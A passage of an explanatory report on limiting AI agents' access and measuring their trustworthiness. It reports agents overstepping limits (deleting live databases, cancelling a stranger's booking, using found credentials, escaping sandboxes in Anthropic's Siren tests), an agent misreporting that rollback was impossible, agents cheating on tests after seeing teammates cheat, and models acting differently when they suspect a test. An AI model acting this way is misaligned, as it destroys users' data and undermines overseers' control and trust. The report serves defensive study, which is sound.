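*F*(*d*₁) ∪ *F*(*d*₂) ∪ … ∪ *F*(*d*ₙ), for all *d* in *D*

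A short list of allowed sites isn't necessarily a strict one. Ten sites that only serve documentation may be safer than a single site that accepts uploads from anyone. In the repository task, the engineer allows GitHub so that the agent can push a branch, but people also use GitHub to publish code and comment on strangers' projects. A narrow GitHub token doesn't fully solve this problem, because it limits only what the agent can do as the engineer. The agent could still send data through somebody else's account, which is where the Cowork files went.

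An agent's access can also grow after the user approves it. A tool that runs on someone else's server can change at any time, so Anthropic suggests trying unvetted tools on fake data first. The connection to the model may also give an agent more access than it seems to. CoSAI (2026) describes a test in which some agents that had already found a flaw in their sandbox reached blocked sites through the model provider's web service. It recommends treating every permitted channel, including the connection to the model, as a possible leak.

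Nobody can list everything a service as large as GitHub can do, so a useful check has to examine each request, including which account or record it affects.

### Reaching a service and having authority over a record

*Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (Axios, 2026) describes a case from Australia in which a man asked his AI agent to book a sold-out fitness class. The agent found a flaw that let it book classes months beyond the usual limit. He then asked it to move him up a waitlist. The agent discovered that the booking system let one customer cancel another's reservation, and it removed a stranger from the list. It could not reverse this, according to Australia's cyber security agency, ASD (2026).

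CoSAI separates this case from the breakouts at AI companies. The agent had permission to use the booking system and never left any sandbox, so better isolation would not have helped. A sandbox decides whether an agent can reach a service, but the gym needed a rule about whose reservation the agent could change. CoSAI wants every action tied to the person the agent acts for, the action, the record and any conditions. If *u* is the customer and *r* is a reservation, the missing rule was

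allow cancel(*r*) only if owner(*r*) = *u*

A capability for the man's own reservation would have had the same effect, because it would not have opened anyone else's.

The gym's software was the natural place for this rule because it records who owns each reservation. The customer could have required approval before any cancellation, which is close to what ASD advises when an agent deals with other people's services. But he had asked only to move up a list and had little reason to expect a cancellation. CoSAI says the agent had legitimate access. That is true of the booking system as a whole, but presumably nobody at the gym meant to let customers cancel each other's places. A person booking a class might never have found the flaw. Many small services may have similar flaws that did little harm while few people looked for them.

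Authority over records also has to survive delegation. When one agent passes work to another, CoSAI wants the second agent's authority to be no wider than the first's:

authority(second agent) ⊆ authority(first agent) ⊆ authority(user)

If a service can't express the narrower limit, it should refuse the request. CoSAI advises that tool servers exchange the user's token for one that covers only the operation in question, instead of passing it on. Another reason to avoid shared credentials is that an agent using a person's credentials can leave logs that implicate that person, as CoSAI warns in introducing its framework for agent identity. If the repository agent pushes with the engineer's token and overwrites a colleague's work, GitHub's records may make it look as if the engineer did it.

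### Files that matter outside the sandbox

Zed's developers acknowledge that an agent can obey every limit and still do damage by writing a file that a program outside the sandbox later runs.

The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI agents, found seven weaknesses of this general kind in four coding tools: Cursor, Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. Most now have fixes. Google rated its two Antigravity flaws as hard to exploit and did not patch them.

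An attacker would need a developer to trust a malicious repository. Pillar considers that an everyday risk. Anthropic says its own users install packages from untrusted sources several times a week, which supports Pillar's view.

According to Techzine's summary of the findings, a sandbox protects the computer only if all the software outside it treats the agent's files as untrusted. This condition is hard to meet because people use coding agents to produce files they intend to run. Pillar's chief executive, writing in SC Media, extends the security boundary to every system that can receive, trust or act on an agent's output. For the repository task, this would include the build server, colleagues' laptops and eventually customers' machines. No sandbox can enclose all of these, but the engineer can use the list to see where somebody needs to check the code.

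Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let code run in Claude Code before the user had agreed to anything. The fix was to make Claude Code wait for the user's answer before acting on a project's settings. Saved notes can create a similar problem, because some agents reload them at startup. Anthropic expects attackers to plant instructions in these notes, since the agent would reload them every time it starts.

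### Agents that destroyed data

In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database while Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying it out. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reports that the system was under a "code and action freeze" at the time. The agent's commands still worked, so the freeze evidently didn't limit its access.

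The agent told Lemkin that it had panicked and that a rollback would not work. He recovered the data manually, so the agent was wrong about the rollback, and its claim that it panicked deserves little weight either. Replit later introduced an automatic separation between the development and live databases, which would have prevented the loss.

Keeping an agent in a separate environment doesn't protect production data if the agent can find a credential that works in both. On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that this took nine seconds, and that some firms then couldn't find records for customers who had come to collect their cars. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a version of the system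 for trying out changes. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, it ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it without asking. On the user's machine, it found a token for Railway, the company that hosted the database, and used it to delete the storage volume with the live data. The token was very similar to the forgotten GitHub token in the repository example.

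In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's account of the deletion. Railway offered tokens limited to one project and environment, but the one the agent used covered the customer's whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the setup process didn't make the narrower option obvious. Customers who deleted a volume from Railway's dashboard could undo the deletion within 48 hours, but the agent used a different route, where deletion was immediate. A token limited to staging would have prevented the deletion, and a delay would have made it easy to reverse. Railway now applies the delay to all deletions.

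Techzine reported that the backups were also gone and that PocketOS could not fully recover several months of data. Railway says the backups only appeared unavailable and that it restored everything. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes the founder of PocketOS confirming the recovery.

In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reported that an agent with access to the production server had deleted a finished season of *The Challenge*, a Swedish television production. The backup system had failed, so the producers had to edit the season again from the raw footage. The details come from a newspaper's unnamed sources and don't include the agent's task. If it only needed to find or copy files, read-only access would have prevented the deletion. Otherwise,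 the producers needed a working backup that the agent couldn't change.

The Decoder, drawing on the *Financial Times*, reports that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, which had the same permissions as its operator, caused a 13-hour outage in Amazon's cloud business in December 2025 when it deleted and recreated an environment. Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* adds that the engineer didn't need a second person's approval, which is normally required. Amazon blames human error, specifically a misconfigured role, and says that the outage affected one cost-tracking service in one region and could have happened with any tool. It has since made peer review mandatory for production access. Either that review or a narrower role could have prevented the outage.

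The companies' explanation is partly right, since in each case a person or a company had left the agent with too much access. But the damage happened only because the agents then reportedly used that access badly. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. A handful of incidents can't show whether they are, because nobody has counted the sessions in which agents had the same access and nothing went wrong.

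### Remedies and their limits

Read-only access is probably the simplest way to prevent destructive actions. Anthropic says a company can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more broadly than one that can change live data. But read-only access doesn't prevent leaks, and both of Anthropic's leaks began with Claude reading files it had access to. It also can't be used for tasks that require the agent to change something.

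Credentials can be limited in scope and duration. Revoking Cowork's session token, for example, doesn't affect the user's own login. CoSAI recommends creating credentials for each task and revoking them automatically at the end. Short expiry times mainly help with credentials that people leave where an agent can find them. If an agent finds a one-hour token at a random moment in the year after its creation, the token has about a 1 in 8,760 chance of still working. Short expiry times help much less once an agent holds a working token, because at nine seconds per deletion it could delete 400 databases in an hour. Only a narrower scope, which somebody has to choose, would limit that damage.

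An agent can do routine work without interruption if only irreversible steps need approval. In an example from SC Media's commentary, an agent that reconciles invoices can read records and propose corrections freely, but it needs separate authorization to change a supplier's bank details or make a payment. The payment system enforces this requirement whatever the agent concludes. Such steps should be fairly rare, so a person is more likely to read these requests than their hundredth request to approve a shell command.

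It can be hard to know which steps are irreversible. At Railway, a deletion could be undone only if it was requested through the dashboard, so someone who knew only the dashboard might have approved the deletion believing they could undo it. Railway's 48-hour delay is a better solution because it makes deletions reversible for everyone. Still, somebody has to notice the deletion within that time, and the delay may not help if an agent erases records inside the database and leaves the volume in place.

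Separate copies of data let an agent make mistakes where they don't matter. A copy that contains real customer records can leak as easily as the original, though, and one with invented records may not reproduce the fault the agent is trying to fix. Backups are copies too, and their value depends on what can destroy them:

P(permanent loss) = P(data destroyed) × P(backup fails, given that the data is destroyed)

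Suppose an agent destroys a company's data in 1 run in 1,000, and the backup fails 1 time in 20. If the two failures are independent, the company permanently loses data in 1 run in 20,000. If the agent's credential can also delete the backup, the backup may be lost almost every time the data is, which raises the risk of permanent loss back to about 1 in 1,000. A backup therefore needs its own credential, and somebody should occasionally try restoring from it. The Swedish producers apparently didn't learn that their backup had failed until they needed it.

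### The repository task with narrower access

The failing test requires the same five kinds of access as before, but the engineer can narrow each of them:

| Access | A narrower version | Harm that remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Read the repository | This repository only, after someone removes any passwords left in it | The agent includes private information in the pull request |
| Write to the working copy | A disposable copy, with the agent's own settings read-only | A faulty fix, or a file that does damage when a colleague's tools open it |
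| Run commands | Inside the sandbox, with a test database of invented records | The fix works on invented records and fails on real ones |
| Reach the internet | The model, and a package source that the agent can't write to, through a proxy that checks accounts as well as addresses | A malicious package, or a mistake in the proxy |
| Hold a GitHub credential | A token for this session and repository, which stays outside the sandbox behind a proxy that only lets the agent add to one branch | The agent adds bad code to its own branch |

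The proxy in the last row is needed because even GitHub's fine-grained tokens cover a whole repository. It also stops the agent from erasing earlier versions of the branch, so the engineer can undo whatever the agent pushes.

Running the repository's workflows on the new code and merging it should both still require a person's approval. Workflows may have access to credentials that the agent never had, and a merge puts the code on colleagues' machines. GitHub's agent stops before both steps by default.

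If the cause of the failure is in a second repository, the agent can't access that repository with its token. It has to tell the engineer, who can issue another token or fix that part themselves. The PocketOS agent also ran into a credentials problem, but it could access a token that covered the whole account.

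## Can an agent's trustworthiness be measured?

An engineer who has restricted an agent's access will eventually want to widen it, because the agent has to make a request whenever a task needs more. Suppose the repository agent has done well for months, and the engineer considers giving it a token that also covers a second repository. A measurement could justify this if it set an upper limit on how often the agent would misuse the new access, and if that limit multiplied by the possible damage were a loss the company could accept. For that limit to be reliable, the trials would have to resemble the real work, someone would have to notice the failures, and the agent would have to behave the same way when nobody is testing it.

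### What a clean record proves

The 3/*n* bound for a clean record follows from a short calculation. Suppose an agent fails each trial with probability *p*, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

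In the test that Trajectory Labs ran for Anthropic, none of 720 attempts to misdirect Claude Code succeeded, so the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3/720, or 0.4%. But the 720 attempts were ten runs each of 72 scenarios. If an agent that resists a scenario once will always resist it, the repeats add no information and the bound is 3/72, or 4.2%. The correct bound is probably between the two. If ρ is the correlation between repeats of the same scenario, the 720 attempts are equivalent to about 720/(1 + 9ρ) independent ones. A correlation of 0.5 gives 131 independent attempts and a bound of 2.3%.

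The difference matters once money is involved. The losses below use the invented figures for the repository task, in which a leak costs $2 million, or $50,000 if the cloud key stays outside the sandbox:

| Trials counted | Highest plausible failure rate | Expected loss per attack, $2 million leak | Expected loss per attack, $50,000 leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 720 attempts | 0.4% | $8,300 | $210 |
| 72 scenarios | 4.2% | $83,000 | $2,100 |

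The figures in the table are upper bounds, and the real losses could be far lower. They are also losses per attack, and most tasks don't involve an attack. If one task in 10,000 does, the highest figure in the table works out to about $8 per task. Moving the key out of the sandbox cuts the loss by a factor of 40 without any testing. To lower the upper bound that much by testing alone, the company would have to run 2,880 distinct scenarios without a failure.

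The 4.2% upper bound covers only attacks like the ones in the test. Johann Rehberger says his attack on auto mode works 80% of the time, which doesn't contradict the bound because his attack didn't come from the set the test sampled.

The upper bound on the failure rate is higher still if some failures go undetected. If a monitor catches only a share *c* of failures, a record with no detected failures supports a bound of 3/(*cn*), so the bound doubles when the monitor catches only half. Anthropic concedes that "any probabilistic defense has a non-zero miss rate", and a model that searches logs for misbehaviour is such a defence.

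### The same model under different instructions

A failure rate describes a model in a particular setting. The 100-fold drop OpenAI measured after the Hugging Face incident came from replacing the light, generic prompts it uses to evaluate research models with a production harness and system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model).

The experiments behind that result were preliminary, and OpenAI says the tendency can drop that far, not that it always does. It also gives no absolute rates, which matter because a hundredfold drop from 50% leaves one failure in 200 runs, while the same drop from 1% leaves one in 10,000. OpenAI names ChatGPT's harness in one passage of its report and Codex's in another, and it doesn't separate the effect of the harness from that of the prompt. A company that writes its own instructions for the same model can't assume it will get the same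 benefit.

An average can also stay flat while behaviour gets worse. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the main model in the incident and found that the overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents had hardly changed, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data the agents weren't meant to share, had risen sharply.

### Siren

Siren is Anthropic's most direct attempt to measure whether an agent respects its limits. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes it as a set of routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes. Unlike SandboxEscapeBench, which measures whether an agent can escape when told to, Siren never tells the agent to escape. The way out is also easy to find, so the result depends mostly on whether the agent chooses to use it.

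Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) describes how Anthropic tested whether its agents would escape, using more than 1,700 scenarios built from 26 sandboxes that range from light separation to full virtual machines. The agent gets an ordinary system administration job, which in some scenarios it can't finish from inside the sandbox. Something that would help is placed outside, such as a credential, an important file or an imitation of an internet service. The instructions may stress urgency or ask for a thorough search, but AI judges rejected any wording that gave permission to leave. A second sandbox, cut off from the internet, surrounds the whole test.

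Anthropic separately counted how often a model reached outside and how often it used what it found in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed, which Anthropic calls misaligned use. Looking counted as reaching outside, even if the attempt failed. Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but misaligned use occurred in only 0.6% to 1.6%. For two earlier models, Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5, it occurred in 12.7% and 25.8%. Some press accounts, including *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* (2026), give the recent models' rates of misaligned use as their rates of attempted escape, which makes these models look much more obedient than they were.

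Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* describes a typical case of misaligned use in which the agent reads a credential outside the sandbox and runs a command with it, having concluded that its task allows this. The overeager agent that tries a forgotten GitHub token is an example.

Attempts to reach outside the sandbox fell by 68% to 96%, depending on the model, when Anthropic added a description of the sandbox and six rules to the system prompt. The rules barred the agent from reading the host's files outside its workspace, for example, and told it to stop and report when it lacked access it needed. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026), Anthropic puts the rate of attempts for recent models at about 2% or less with the rules in place. Mythos 5 still reached outside in nearly a quarter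 of scenarios.

A few lines of text are well worth adding to any agent's instructions, and some of what looks like a bad disposition may be uncertainty about where the boundary is. But the operating system doesn't enforce these instructions, and the result for Mythos 5 shows how much their effect depends on the model. Anthropic also gave the models a tool for reporting a flaw in the sandbox, so they had less reason to deal with one on their own. The tool lowered the rate of reaching outside the sandbox by 7 to 33 percentage points.

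Anthropic warns that none of these rates estimates how often the same behaviour occurs in real use, because it designed the scenarios to tempt the models and ran them without its products' safeguards. It also can't fully explain the improvement. Part of it comes from training that discourages crossing boundaries, but Anthropic doesn't think this is enough to explain Mythos 5.2's results. A developer who doesn't know why a behaviour went away can't be confident that it won't return in the next model.

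### When a teammate cheats first

Most evaluations have one agent do one task alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents, on how other agents affect an agent's behavior. Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't finish the task. In the team experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' submissions, usually labeled to show whether an automatic check had accepted each one.

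The model in most of the experiments was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Its behaviour ranged from nearly honest to almost always dishonest, although the rule against cheating never changed:

| What the agent had seen | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| A teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| A sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
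| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |

The rows come from separate experiments, so small differences between them mean little, but the difference between 7% and 94% is large. Someone who tested this model alone and found 7% would have been badly misled about how it would behave in a team.

Vaid considers two explanations for the copying. The label may act as permission, which fits both the effect of the single sentence about acceptance and the agents' written reasoning. Or the record may supply a method that works, which would explain why agents also copied rejected cheats. Both probably contribute. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Withdrawing permission therefore helped, but most agents still used the method.

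The habit of cheating lasted as long as the conversation did. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. New agents that took over with only the first agent's notes cheated 39% of the time. Starting a new session between tasks looks like an easy precaution.

Another of the experiments shows that repeated trials can mislead. Vaid planted one persistent cheater in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose to 30% within four rounds. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. A tester who used only the second problem would have calculated a ceiling of 0.1% on the rate of cheating.

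Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. If those cases were independent, the upper bound on its cheating rate is 3.6%, but if they were 14 problems run six times each, as in most of the experiments, the cautious bound is about 19%. The ranking of models also may not hold in other settings. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied its teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, so the results are weak evidence of how often cheating begins in ordinary teams and much better evidence of what happens once it has begun.

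### Low risk for the wrong reason

An agent can have a clean record because it is unwilling to do serious harm or because it is unable to. Trust based on inability doesn't carry over to a more capable model, even one that is no more inclined to break rules. CyberScoop reports that AISI found no relation between a model's capability and its propensity to cheat, and that its researchers suspect differences in training explain why some models cheat more than others. But a more capable model can do more damage each time it cheats, so the risk can grow even if the measured rate of cheating stays the same.

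The models in AISI's study often did not acknowledge what they had done. When a user challenged them, fewer than half said that breaking the rules had been wrong. Asking an agent is therefore a poor way to find out whether it followed the rules.

### Tests that the model recognizes

All of these measurements assume that an agent behaves the same way in a test as in real use, but models have been good at telling the two apart for some time. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a 2025 study in which the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.95 at distinguishing tests of agents from real use, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had tried to identify the particular benchmark it was taking. According to The Decoder, the model arrived at this strategy independently in 18 runs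 and succeeded in two of them. In four others, it abandoned the task entirely to search for the benchmark.

In Siren, the four recent models mentioned the possibility of a test in their reasoning in 43% to 67% of scenarios, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older models. The newer models also behaved better, perhaps only because they suspected a test. Anthropic says it can't tell whether suspicion causes the restraint or whether training produced both.

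The published figures do limit how much suspicion could explain. Let *s* be the share of scenarios in which a model suspects a test, *a* its failure rate when it does, and *b* its failure rate when it doesn't. The test then measures

*m* = *sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*

In the worst case, a suspicious model never misbehaves, so *a* is zero and *b* = *m*/(1 − *s*). The highest rate of suspicion among the recent models is 67%, and their highest rate of misaligned use is 1.6%, which together give a *b* of 4.8%. That is three times the measured rate but well below the 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, so the suspicion models express can't explain the whole improvement. But a model may also suspect a test without writing it down, in which case the true correction would be larger.

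A test can also make an agent look less trustworthy than it is. Oscar O'Rahilly, one of Siren's designers, says that in other experiments Claude sometimes kept to its limits better when it believed the situation was real, according to *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты*. This makes some sense, because breaking into a simulated company harms nobody. BTW Media reports that in Anthropic's own hacking tests, where the instructions described a simulation but internet access was open, one model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into a real application before it stopped.

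If so, mistaking real work for a test is itself dangerous. The 2025 study found that every model guessed "test" too often. An engineer who names a server "test-db" and fills it with real records makes this mistake more likely.

### What imperfect tests are good for

People who run these tests can accept most of these criticisms and still argue that the tests show which models are less trustworthy. Siren's figures may be far from the rates in real use, but under the same conditions Mythos 5 misused what it found at least 16 times as often as any of the four recent models, and it's hard to imagine a bias that would reverse that order.

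Tests also find faults, which takes hardly any statistics because a single failure proves that failure is possible. The failure rate, however, remains uncertain even after hundreds of successes. Anthropic now runs Siren on new models before release and has used it to tune auto mode. The study also found that writing down the sandbox's rules helps, and this practical finding holds even if every percentage in the study is off by a factor of three.

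This defence is sound for choosing a model and repairing it. It is weaker for deciding how much access to grant, because the size of the loss depends on the actual rate. An engineer who knows that one model is 16 times safer than another still doesn't know whether it is safe enough to hold a second token. Rankings can also change with the setting, as the conflicting results on Claude and GPT models suggest. And a test becomes less useful if developers train on closely similar situations, since the score can then improve faster than behaviour elsewhere.

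### Better evidence

The easiest improvement would be to spread the same number of runs over more scenarios. Trying 720 different attacks once each would support a ceiling of 0.4% without any dispute over how to count repeated runs. Testers could also run the agent with the prompt, tools and permissions it will have in deployment, include other agents if it will work with them, and keep some scenarios secret from the people who train the model.

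Records of real work avoid some of the problems of artificial tests. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overstepping and some form of deception. The list can't show how often agents misbehave, because nobody knows how many sessions went well and the best-concealed cases are presumably missing. Anthropic has searched its own transcripts more systematically. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that automated monitors found no recent internal evaluation in which a model broke through its sandbox tooling to reach outside resources, but did find models exploiting configuration mistakes, without compromising anything outside.

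METR wants companies to log such incidents routinely and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the investigators would need complete transcripts, staff interviews, and the ability to rerun the models in similar situations. They would also search the training data for earlier examples of the behaviour, and ideally retrain a model without some of that data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR admits a full investigation could take weeks or months. But it is the only kind of evidence on the list that could show why a model improved, which Siren's designers could not explain for Mythos 5.2.

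An ordinary company can't retrain a model, but it can test its agent during real work. The engineer could leave a decoy token on the laptop that opens nothing and raises an alarm when anyone uses it. Each session in which the agent comes across the token is then a trial under real conditions, with few signs that it is a test. If a thousand varied sessions passed without an alarm, the estimated upper limit on how often the agent uses the token would be about 0.3% of encounters. That might justify giving the agent access to a second repository where it can only add to its own branch.

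## What do restrictions cost, and how much autonomy is worth granting?

A decoy token can help the engineer estimate the risk of giving the agent access to a second repository, but the decision also depends on the drawbacks of refusing. Each permission prompt takes somebody's attention, and a blocked command can leave work unfinished. Most published figures on these drawbacks come from companies that sell agents.

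### How much less often agents stop

Anthropic's figure of 84% fewer permission prompts comes from its own staff, who used Claude Code with the sandbox on. Cursor, which makes a code editor with an agent, measured a smaller effect. Its sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, and most of their remaining requests are for internet access (Haugland, 2026, *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*).

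Handing approvals to a model reduces interruptions too. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, writes for Anthropic that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. The last column below puts these figures on one scale:

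| Change | Published figure | Interruptions left out of every 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox in Cursor | 40% fewer stops | 60 |
| Sandbox in Claude Code | 84% fewer prompts | 16 |
| Auto mode in Claude Code | 9 times longer between interruptions | 11 |
| Auto-review in Codex, which already had a sandbox | About 200 times fewer stops for approval | 0.5 |

Each company started from a different baseline, so the table doesn't rank the products. Claude Code used to ask before almost every command, so there were many prompts to remove. The two reviewers only change who makes the risky decisions, while a sandbox removes those decisions.

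### Does it lead to more work?

Anthropic says that among Team and Enterprise customers, people who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. That is a large difference, but auto mode may not have caused it, because people chose whether to use it and those who use agents most have the strongest reason to do so.

Suppose that auto mode has no effect on output, and that heavy users of agents ship eight pull requests a week while everyone else ships four. If half of the people who use auto mode are heavy users, that group averages six. If a fifth of the people who don't use it are heavy users, that group averages 4.8. Auto mode users would then ship 25% more because a larger share of them are heavy users.

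Anthropic may already have the data for a better estimate of auto mode's effect on output. In August it made auto mode the default for Team customers but left it optional for Enterprise customers, so many Team users changed modes without deciding to. Comparing their output before and after the change with that of Enterprise users over the same weeks would remove much of the bias that arises when users choose their own mode. A count of pull requests would still not measure the quality of the changes or the time colleagues spent reviewing them.

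Anthropic's published customer stories are more specific, though Anthropic presumably picked happy customers. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, started an agent at 10 p.m., and it worked until 5 a.m. and left three pull requests. Nobody was awake to answer prompts, so if the agent had needed manual approval, the first prompt would probably have stopped the work until morning.

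### What isolation costs

Somebody has to configure a sandbox and keep adjusting it. Haugland writes that many commands need unexpected privileges, even for basic tests and builds, so a simple sandbox would break the agent's work. Cursor's agents also wasted effort by repeatedly running the same blocked command. They recovered much better after Cursor changed the error messages to name the restriction and, in some cases, suggest asking for more access.

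Each platform adds its own difficulties. On macOS, Cursor rejected virtual machines because they start too slowly and use too much memory, and containers because they would run only Linux programs. On Windows, it runs its Linux sandbox inside the Windows Subsystem for Linux. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* warns that a sandbox may switch to weaker protection without notifying the user if a container lacks the features it needs. A company that has spent time on a sandbox therefore also has to check that it is actually running.

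Blocked network access causes much of the everyday friction. A coding agent may need a package, a web page or a company service, and OpenAI's engineers complain of agents that stop every few minutes to ask permission for a routine request. An allowlist prevents some of these stops, but someone has to add a site whenever the work changes. At Garner Health, another Anthropic customer, the platform engineering manager described maintaining lists of approved commands as a tedious cycle.

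Isolation can also make a product less reliable. Anthropic moved Cowork's agent loop out of its virtual machine because of start-up failures. With the loop outside, Claude can still answer the user and help find the fault when the virtual machine fails to start. Tools inside the virtual machine also tended to break when Anthropic updated it. Security software cannot see inside the virtual machine, which is a serious obstacle for companies whose compliance rules require them to monitor every laptop. Anthropic advises other developers to plan early for discussing this with such companies.

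The best measurement of the computing cost is an old one. *IsolateGPT* (2024) describes an assistant that runs each app in its own process and requires the user's permission before apps share data. Its designers compared it with an otherwise similar assistant that had no isolation. Both used GPT-4, and both did equally well on the tasks that involved apps. These are the average times per request:

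| Request | Without isolation | With isolation | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No apps | 19.5 seconds | 21.4 seconds | 10% |
| One app | 32.0 seconds | 39.2 seconds | 22% |
| Several apps that exchange data | 24.7 seconds | 49.3 seconds | 99% |
| Several apps that work separately | 30.3 seconds | 65.3 seconds | 116% |

With isolation, about three quarters of requests took at most 30% longer, but at least one in ten took more than twice as long. In a sample of the requests, isolation also made them cost 1.85 times as much. Nearly all the extra time was spent on planning and retrieving stored information, because the model had to work out separately what each app should do. Locking the processes down added very little overhead by comparison. The figures come from an unoptimized prototype that started every app afresh. They also exclude the time a person would have spent answering permission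 requests, because the test granted all permissions automatically.

Newer systems have reduced some of this overhead. Rashidi describes DeltaBox, which saves and restores an agent's state in a few milliseconds by recording only what has changed. An ordinary coding agent that runs its commands under bubblewrap or Seatbelt also avoids the extra planning that slowed IsolateGPT. For such an agent, the time people spend configuring the sandbox and making exceptions probably matters more than the computing time.

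### One day with 1,000 tool calls

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 tool calls in a day, and 100 of them would prompt the user under manual approval. The comparison below combines published rates with invented losses, and it rests on these assumptions:

- One of the 100 calls is dangerous. It is equally likely to do $500 of damage inside the project or $50,000 of damage outside it.
- The user refuses 13.6% of dangerous calls, as Anthropic's testers did, and 3% of harmless ones, which is the share of all prompts that Claude Code users reject.
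- The sandbox removes 84 of the 100 prompts. The other 16 calls need something outside it, and so does any call that would do the $50,000 of damage.
- The classifier misses 11% of dangerous calls and blocks 0.4% of harmless ones, as in Anthropic's tests.

| | Interruptions | Harmless calls stopped | Average loss from the dangerous call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | 100 | 3 | $21,820 |
| Sandbox, with the user approving exceptions | 16 | 0.5 | $21,850 |
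| Sandbox with no exceptions | 0 | 15.5 | $250 |
| Classifier | About 0 | 0.4 | $2,780 |
| No checks | 0 | 0 | $25,250 |

In this example, the sandbox with exceptions spares the user 84 prompts but appears to have no other benefit, because the calculation assumes that every dangerous call reaches the user as a request to leave the sandbox and that the user approves 86% of those requests. Many dangerous calls would never lead to a request. If a malicious test script tries to send a key to a stranger, the sandbox blocks the connection, and the agent may have no reason to ask the user to allow it. If only one in ten of the dangerous calls that need outside access led to a request, the average loss would fall to about $2,400, or to about $525 if a classifier handled those requests instead of the user.

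Most days contain no dangerous call, but the interruptions come every day. Compared with no checks, manual approval saves about $3,430 on a bad day. If each interruption costs $1 of the engineer's time, manual approval pays for itself only if at least one day in 34 is bad. The sandbox with no exceptions saves $25,000 on a bad day. If each harmless call it stops costs $10 to work around, it pays for itself if at least one day in 161 is bad. On the same basis, the classifier costs about $4 a day, plus some computing, so it pays for itself if at least one day in about 5,600 is bad.

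The classifier seems better on these numbers, but the comparison depends on the size of the worst loss. If the damage outside the project were $2 million, the classifier's average loss would rise to about $110,000, while the loss with a strict sandbox would still be $250, provided the sandbox held. An engineer with a valuable key on the laptop therefore has good reason to accept 15 blocked calls a day or, better, to move the key elsewhere.

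### When people switch the rules off

The comparison also assumes that people leave the chosen protection on, but many don't. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point either bypassed permission checks or told it to stop asking about shell commands. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found one settings file that always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with its protections off, so the agent could leave its sandbox at any time.

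People do this because strict rules get in their way, so a stricter rule can protect a company less. If a rule prevents a share *e* of the expected loss and a share *b* of users switch it off, it prevents only

*e*(1 − *b*)

of the loss overall. With invented figures, a strict rule that prevents 90% of the loss but drives 40% of users to switch it off prevents 54%. A looser rule that prevents 70% and loses only 10% of its users prevents 63%.

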